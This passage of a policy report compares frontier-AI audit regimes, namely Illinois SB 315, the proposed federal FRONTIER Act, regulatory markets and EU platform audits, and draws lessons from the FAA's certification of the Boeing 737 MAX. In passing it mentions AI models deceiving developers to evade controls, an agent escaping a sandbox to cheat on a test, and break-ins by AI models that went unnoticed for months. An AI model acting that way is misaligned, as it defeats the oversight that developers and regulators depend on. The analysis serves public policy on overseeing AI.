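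In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits of AI developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 also required audits, but legislators later removed the requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state bills generally failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

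### What Illinois will require

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on a shared template, and the audit requirement is its most important addition.

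The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. The revenue figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. A start-up that spent billions on a powerful model but had $400 million in revenue last year would not need an audit.

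The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. An auditor would have no duty under this law to examine, for example, whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence.

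From 2028, a large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, protects model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. It can change the framework at any time but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Illinois requires the developer to hire an outside party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, though the auditor may still want to be rehired the next year, as Gujarat's auditors did. No official has to approve the developer's choice of auditor, and Illinois has no equivalent of the PCAOB, the American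 board that inspects financial auditors.

The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies. The Act does not expressly guarantee interviews with staff or the chance to run tests on a model. An auditor could argue that these are also necessary, but a developer could reply that staff do not count as "materials".

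The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must explain what type of information it removed and why. The Act lets officials request the report only "with redactions", so the attorney general may have to go to court to read the redacted passages.

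### Which incidents must developers report?

The incident rules start in January 2027, a year before the audits. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition leaves out some alarming events. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, so they would not have qualified on those grounds. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers and officials could easily disagree about whether an agent that escapes from a sandbox to cheat on a test meets that description.

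Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal problems that begin before a model has any customers, as several of the 2026 incidents did. However, the summaries are confidential, and the developers write them themselves.

### Would the fines deter a developer?

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit, hiding an incident, making false statements and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act, but people can still sue under other laws.

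Take the earlier example of a developer that can earn $20 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model a month early. Assume that its framework promised the test and that the yearly audit always covers the release, so p is 1. An honest auditor finds and reports the breach 80% of the time, so q is 0.8. Assume also that the attorney general always sues and wins the maximum. The expected fine is then

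1 × 0.8 × $1 million = $0.8 million

for a first violation and $2.4 million for a later one. Both are far below the $20 million gain. Even if the auditor caught every breach, the fine would be too small.

The result could change if a court found many violations in one decision to release a model. With nine violations, fines could reach $25 million and the expected penalty would be $20 million, so the developer would break even. But the Act doesn't specify how to count violations, and the assumption that the attorney general always wins is generous.

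Publishing a bad report may deter developers more than the fine does. The developer in the example gets away with the breach 20% of the time, so it will comply only if getting caught costs it more than $25 million. The fine for a first breach is at most $1 million, so the other $24 million would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits under other laws and reputational damage. That is less than 5% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. A bad report might well cost the developer that much if a few large customers left, but a report that was vague or had its details removed as trade secrets might cost it nothing.

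The low fines also weaken the audit requirement. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that relies mainly on direct evidence costs $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about money could save by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. A large company would probably not want the publicity, but the gap between the fine and the cost of such an audit gives it a reason to buy the cheapest one that technically qualifies.

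### Does the auditor test safety?

An Illinois auditor will mostly test whether a developer did what it promised. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, who says AI companies now "grade their own homework" and describes the auditor's job as checking whether they keep their safety commitments.

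Under SB 315, outside auditors will assess AI developers, but mostly against standards the developers set themselves. The law requires a developer to explain how it defines a dangerous capability and what it does about one. It does not set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous or specify which safeguards are good enough. If a developer promised in its framework that a filter would block 99% of dangerous requests and the filter blocked 90%, the auditor should report a breach, but the same filter would pass if the developer had promised 85%.

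This arrangement can penalize developers for making more specific commitments. A developer that makes ten exact promises gives the auditor ten things to check and could be fined for breaking any of them. A competitor with a vague framework faces less risk of a fine. The outside certification of chemical companies, which set no limit on pollution, had a similar weakness.

Checking compliance would still be useful, because outsiders have mostly had to judge from public documents whether developers kept their promises, while an auditor with internal records could establish this directly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification. The required assessment of internal controls also gives a determined auditor some room to criticise a weak system, even if the developer follows it perfectly.

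The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unless evaluators of frontier AI agree on these standards and practices by 2028, the first auditors may use very different methods and all claim to comply.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a larger role for private organisations, in a system they call regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice and obey that regulator's rules. The government would supervise the private regulators and revoke the licence of any that failed.

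In theory, private regulators would make up for the government's shortage of expertise. Officials would only have to judge whether a regulator's method of testing a model for deception worked, without knowing which method was best. Competition would reward whoever found a cheaper or more accurate test, and private bodies could pay the salaries needed to attract specialists.

Regulators that compete for clients may compete by being lenient. A developer could pick the private regulator least likely to delay its next release. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this, but supervisors would find it hard to measure a regulator's success, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's client has a 5% chance. After three years, there is an 86% chance that the lenient regulator's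 client has caused no catastrophe. The regulator would then keep its licence unless the government examined its work as well as its results.

An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, which was meant to persuade companies to join voluntarily. But this defence could have weakened a victim's case because of an inspection the defendant had paid for. It would also have made certification extremely valuable to the companies most likely to hurt someone, giving them a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

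The 2026 version of SB 813 moved away from that bargain and concentrates on standards for the private bodies, now called independent verification organisations. Virginia's HB 797 covers the same type of organisation. Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a state registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A registry is a modest measure, since being listed does not prove competence, but it would help officials identify auditors. New York City had no registry for its hiring-software audits, so officials there could not say who was doing them.

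### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four colleagues introduced a national version, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, a much broader draft they released in June, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

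The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois audit, sometimes word for word. It then adds licensed independent verification organisations for the largest developers:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Revenue above $500m in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn |
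| Main question | Did the developer follow the Act and its framework? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its precautions adequate? |
| Who approves the checker | Nobody | Nobody | An under secretary of commerce |
| Guaranteed access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Highest usual fine | $1m, then $3m per violation | $1m a day | $1m a day |

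The spending test would cover some of the well-funded start-ups that Illinois misses. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer set their own standard entirely by themselves. The daily fines would come closer to deterring the developer in the example. If it skipped a required test for 30 days, it could owe $30 million. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $24 million, slightly more than it gained.

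Unlike the auditor, a verifier would have to decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its likelihood and size. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, and it would still pass if the chance were 4%. Someone who overestimated the benefits could justify an even larger risk, and the bill doesn't specify how to value lives or whether the developer's own profits count as a benefit.

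Verifiers would send their reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a finding before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the plan is adequate. The under secretary could read the unredacted report and order a new assessment to check the first one, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did when they repeated auditors' measurements. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and perhaps only a handful of companies would be large enough to need one, so losing a single client could severely hurt a verifier's business.

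The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent. A victim would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But careless verifiers, unlike careless accountants, would have little reason to fear a lawsuit, so the threat of losing their licence would be almost the only deterrent. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a proper fix.

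The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a temporary order for up to 45 days, without advance notice if there was no time to give it. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. A developer that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but could normally go to court only after the final order. These powers would be something like the nuclear regulator's ability to close a plant. No one in the government, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

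The incident rules are broader than those in Illinois. Stolen weights or loss of control of a model would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, so a developer would probably have had to report the summer break-ins.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction. Even if Congress passed it soon, the first yearly audits would not be due for a year. The verifiers' assessments would take longer, because the under secretary would first have to write the rules and license a verifier.

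### Other plans in Congress

The Senate has made no more progress than the House. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were working on a bill that sources described as the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

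On 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a different bill, which would create an AI Safety Board. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected and that Warner promised to keep trying. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection shows only that one senator opposed passing it that way.

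On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill of Anthropic's that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce issue an order first and defend it in court later.

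The difference matters most when officials have little time. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, even a few weeks in court could be too slow. But an official who can stop a model before a judge has seen any evidence might misuse that power against a company the administration dislikes. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and written reasons reduce that danger but don't remove it. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's version weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

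### Supporters and opponents

The developers do not oppose all regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company also urged Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them, but its own leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

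OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. This makes commercial sense because matching laws would give developers much of the uniformity they want from Congress, and rules that resemble a large developer's existing practices require it to change little. Such rules may still be good, but a company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law is demanding.

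Safety groups tend to like the proposed federal audits and dislike the limits on states. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected to pre-emption, which would displace state laws on the same subject. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group ARI, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but concluded that the harm from its sweeping pre-emption would outweigh the good in the rest of the draft.

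The draft also drew opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For three years, the draft would have blocked state rules on developing AI models, including a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. Many civil-society groups care about harms such as discrimination, fraud and the misuse of people's work, which a federal law about catastrophes would largely not address.

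Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers in general. Trump has also issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Senator Brian Schatz and several colleagues want to repeal that order (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026)). An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but only Congress or the courts can override one. In 2025, senators considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for several years, but voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

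### One national law or several state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt less state law than the June draft. States could not impose their own duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reports. They could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

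Within those three areas, however, the bill drops the June draft's three-year limit on pre-emption. It would presumably override state laws as soon as it passed, because it sets no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and get their first audits. During that year, they might be subject to neither the core of SB 53 nor any equivalent federal duty. Congress could fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal audits begin.

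A single federal law has advantages. A developer releases much the same model in every state, so three separate audits of the same safeguards would waste the time of scarce specialists. The federal government can also use classified knowledge about weapons and deal with foreign governments, which a state emergency agency is poorly placed to do. And because a developer can't easily build a different model for each state, it may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. People in the other 49 states would then live under a rule that their own legislators never voted on.

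State laws have so far conflicted less than critics feared. Illinois copied most of its definitions from California and New York, and the main practical conflicts concern deadlines and paperwork. A company can satisfy both the 15-day and the 72-hour rule by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois also barred its cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago could not pass an equivalent of New York City's hiring law for those models.

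State laws also let legislators learn from each other, but only if the laws differ for long enough to produce evidence. From 2028, researchers could compare what Illinois audits uncover with what developers disclosed under California's rules, unless federal law pre-empts the state laws before then. If auditors keep finding breaches that the disclosures missed, Congress will have good grounds to require audits nationally. If auditors find nothing, that could mean developers are careful or auditors are lenient, and Congress could require some repeat audits to find out which.

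Illinois offers a compromise that keeps its law in place but lets a developer satisfy the requirements by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, including one with audits at least as strict. A developer that breaks the federal rules also breaks the Illinois law. The developer would need only one audit, and the state could still withdraw the designation if the federal government weakened its rules. But the developer would depend on state officials to agree that the federal audit was good enough, and officials in different states could decide differently.

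## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Under the FRONTIER Act, a government department could order a developer to suspend an AI model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has had similar powers over aircraft for decades. It can refuse to approve a design, limit a factory's output, fine the manufacturer and ground a whole fleet. But in March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a dangerous flaw in its flight-control software. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

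### How the FAA certifies aircraft

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval at three stages. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers how the factory builds it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished plane matches the design and is safe to fly. For a type certificate, the company and the FAA first agree which rules apply. The company then submits tests and analyses, and someone has to decide whether they satisfy each rule.

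The FAA often delegates certification work to the manufacturer by authorising some of the company's employees to make findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays its authorised employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an inquiry by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, notes that most regulators delegate because it gives them a larger pool of experts. Certifying an airliner can take five years and produces a huge number of documents, and the people who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. Boeing's unit for delegated work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. Without delegation, the FAA would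 have needed far more engineers or taken much longer to certify new planes.

The FAA at first let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, then handed over more as the project went on. The later transfers included safety documents about the software that contributed to the crashes.

The MAX was also an update of a plane first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed or that the changes affected. The sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were the same as before, so nobody had to re-examine them, even though new software depended on them.

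### A more powerful system

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle sensors. At first it worked only in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser further.

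Under the FAA's system, the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous", so the probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, its safety assessment multiplied two probabilities:

chance of the system failing × chance of flying in the relevant conditions ≤ 1/10,000,000

Boeing put the second probability at 1 in 1,000, so the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000. The joint review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to prove a system safe.

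The "hazardous" rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. In that time MCAS, moving the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, would shift it by slightly over 1 degree. The review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind this assumption. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify using only one sensor.

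The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes that, after the redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed. The Columbian, however, reports that a revised assessment in 2016 rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing may have updated the rating without repeating the failure analysis. The joint review found that some of the documents Boeing gave the FAA still described the older, weaker system.

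### What the FAA didn't know

A few hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. FAA test pilots knew that MCAS now worked in more situations, but according to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's certification engineers and the official who approved the manual change did not. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two requests.

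*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) explains that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not include MCAS. Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX seem as much like the old 737 as possible. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

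Boeing's delegated employees could have told the FAA what it was missing. The House committee documented four cases in which they did not:

| Date | What delegated employees knew or did | Did they tell the FAA? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 onwards | At least four knew that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds | No evidence that they did |
| 2013 | One agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra scrutiny and training | No evidence of it |
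| 2016 | One worried about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activations | No |
| 2017 | One agreed to wait until 2020 to fix a sensor warning that did not work on most MAX planes | No |

The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also made it hard for them to speak freely to the FAA, because they had to try to resolve a problem inside the company first and give their unit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA.

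The FAA's own experts also faced pressure, a problem that more engineers alone would not have solved. Their managers sided with Boeing against them over lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that the agency would address safety concerns.

### Five months between crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own, but it did not ground the MAX. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the flaw.

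FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. They asked Boeing detailed questions in January 2019 and drafted a report, which found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second plane crashed. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA had the legal power to act sooner, but its managers still expected a software fix and pilot instructions to be enough.

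### Established facts and disputes

Investigators agree that a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS in both crashes, and that important FAA staff did not understand the system when they certified the plane. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that this process did not give enough independence to the Boeing employees to whom the FAA delegated certification work.

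People disagree more about why the FAA failed. Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, blamed regulatory capture. In a statement published by AJOT, the committee's senior Republicans emphasised that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that now needed review. Both explanations can be true, since an agency can follow a process that gives the company it regulates too much influence.

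People also dispute how far Boeing deliberately deceived the FAA. In January 2021 the company admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them the next year. Some people blamed the airlines' pilots and mechanics. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had malfunctioned on the same plane, and an extra pilot in the cockpit realised that the crew could cut power to the stabiliser. A crew could survive the fault, but Boeing had not told most pilots that MCAS existed.

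Nobody can prove that less delegation would have prevented the crashes. The joint review team thought FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS, but it concluded that extensive delegation is not dangerous if the regulator supervises it properly.

### The 2020 law and the door-plug accident

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them, and the FAA must approve the individuals who do delegated work. The act also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the law allows larger fines for pressuring delegated staff. HSToday reports that Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such pressure. Boeing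 stood to lose far more on the Southwest contract alone, though the settled cases concerned different conduct.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself instead of delegating the task to Boeing, but its inspectors did not catch the missing bolts, which are hard to see behind the cabin wall of a finished plane.

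The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX planes a month and put more inspectors in the factories. A later inspector general audit still found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to find and fix production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that, even after the new law, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a plane the colleague considered non-compliant so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

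The FAA has since loosened its restrictions. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors took weekly turns issuing airworthiness certificates. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing certify all its new MAX and 787 planes. By then the monthly limit had risen to 47. The FAA says its inspectors can now look for defects earlier in production, which might have caught the missing bolts.

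The weekly comparison was a sensible test, but Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching their results. They may become more lenient now that the comparison is over. The FAA could find out by rechecking a random sample of the planes the inspectors approve, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat.

In October 2026 the FAA certified the largest version of the plane, the MAX 10, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing has built another 737 production line but must pass an FAA audit before delivering planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule that let Boeing reassess only the changed parts of an old design.

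### Why flying is still so safe

The MAX was an exception in a very safe industry. When the joint review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The American record ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

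Better engines, navigation and training explain much of this record, but aviation also has an unusually good system for learning from failure. Airlines and manufacturers must report accidents and many kinds of malfunction. Pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and they report it promptly. Regulators can ground every plane of a type while they investigate.

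The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, is independent of the FAA and can criticise it. It cannot order changes, but it publishes its recommendations and the FAA must respond. When a crash happens abroad, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the country where the plane was designed takes part. American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed publicly about the causes of the second MAX crash. International rules restrict what participants can disclose during an investigation, which limited the evidence available to the joint review.

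### What an AI regulator would need

An AI regulator needs enough experts to decide for itself what deserves attention, though not as many as the developers have. If developers make that choice, they may overlook the equivalent of MCAS, or decide that a new model needs no safety report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The regulator could require direct review of anything new that affects a critical safeguard, and reopen an assessment when the developer changes what a system can do. Governments elsewhere, including the European Union, also have trouble hiring people for this work.

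Staff who check models on a regulator's behalf would need a way to contact the regulator without going through their managers. Several people at Boeing had raised the right questions years before the crashes. Banning retaliation, as California does, may not be enough, because employees may still fear being passed over for promotion. A regulator could reduce that fear by interviewing safety staff regularly, so that speaking to officials does not mark anyone as a whistleblower.

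AI also lacks an independent accident investigator. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face break-in and asked them to look at a limited period. A body like the National Transportation Safety Board could decide how far back to look and demand the records it needed. It would depend on compulsory incident reports even more than aviation investigators do, because a plane crash is hard to miss, while the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months.

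## The European Union's platform audits and its AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can demand an AI developer's records, test its models and order it to withdraw a model. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gained its powers to enforce the AI Act only in August 2026. The Commission has had longer to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the largest online platforms published two rounds of outside audits, in late 2024 and late 2025. Both laws combine the three designs: companies assess their own risks, outsiders check some of the work, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

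### How the platform audits work

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, each company must assess whether its service contributes to "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children or elections, and must reduce the risks it finds. An independent auditor then checks whether the company has complied with these duties and dozens of narrower ones, such as those on advertising and user complaints.

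The platform chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bans fees that depend on the result. The audit firm also cannot sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, and its auditors still filed false reports.

The DSA requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. An auditor investigating why a video app shows teenagers so many dieting videos can therefore read the records and question the engineers. Illinois, by contrast, expressly guarantees its AI auditors only the necessary "materials".

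For each duty, the auditor reaches one of four results, which KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) sets out:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has reservations about the test it applied.
- **Negative:** it did not comply.
- **Disclaimer:** the auditor had too little evidence to form an opinion.

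The auditor also gives an overall opinion. If this is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them, but must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It then publishes the audit and its response, without confidential details.

### Two rounds of mostly negative opinions

KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, compared both rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

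| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an earlier article by KPMG staff in Compact, reported 18 negative opinions in the first round, apparently because it counted as negative the two platforms whose auditors gave no overall opinion.

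The overall opinions look much worse than the individual ones because a single failure makes the whole audit negative. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to which platforms are the most dangerous. The duty that platforms failed most often was a modest one: promptly telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of audit reports had a negative opinion on it.

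KPMG describes the trend as a steady improvement, and platforms did have more time to set up their procedures. But the percentages for individual duties exclude any duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The second round also included four new platforms, and X, which received a very critical audit in 2024, had a different auditor in 2025.

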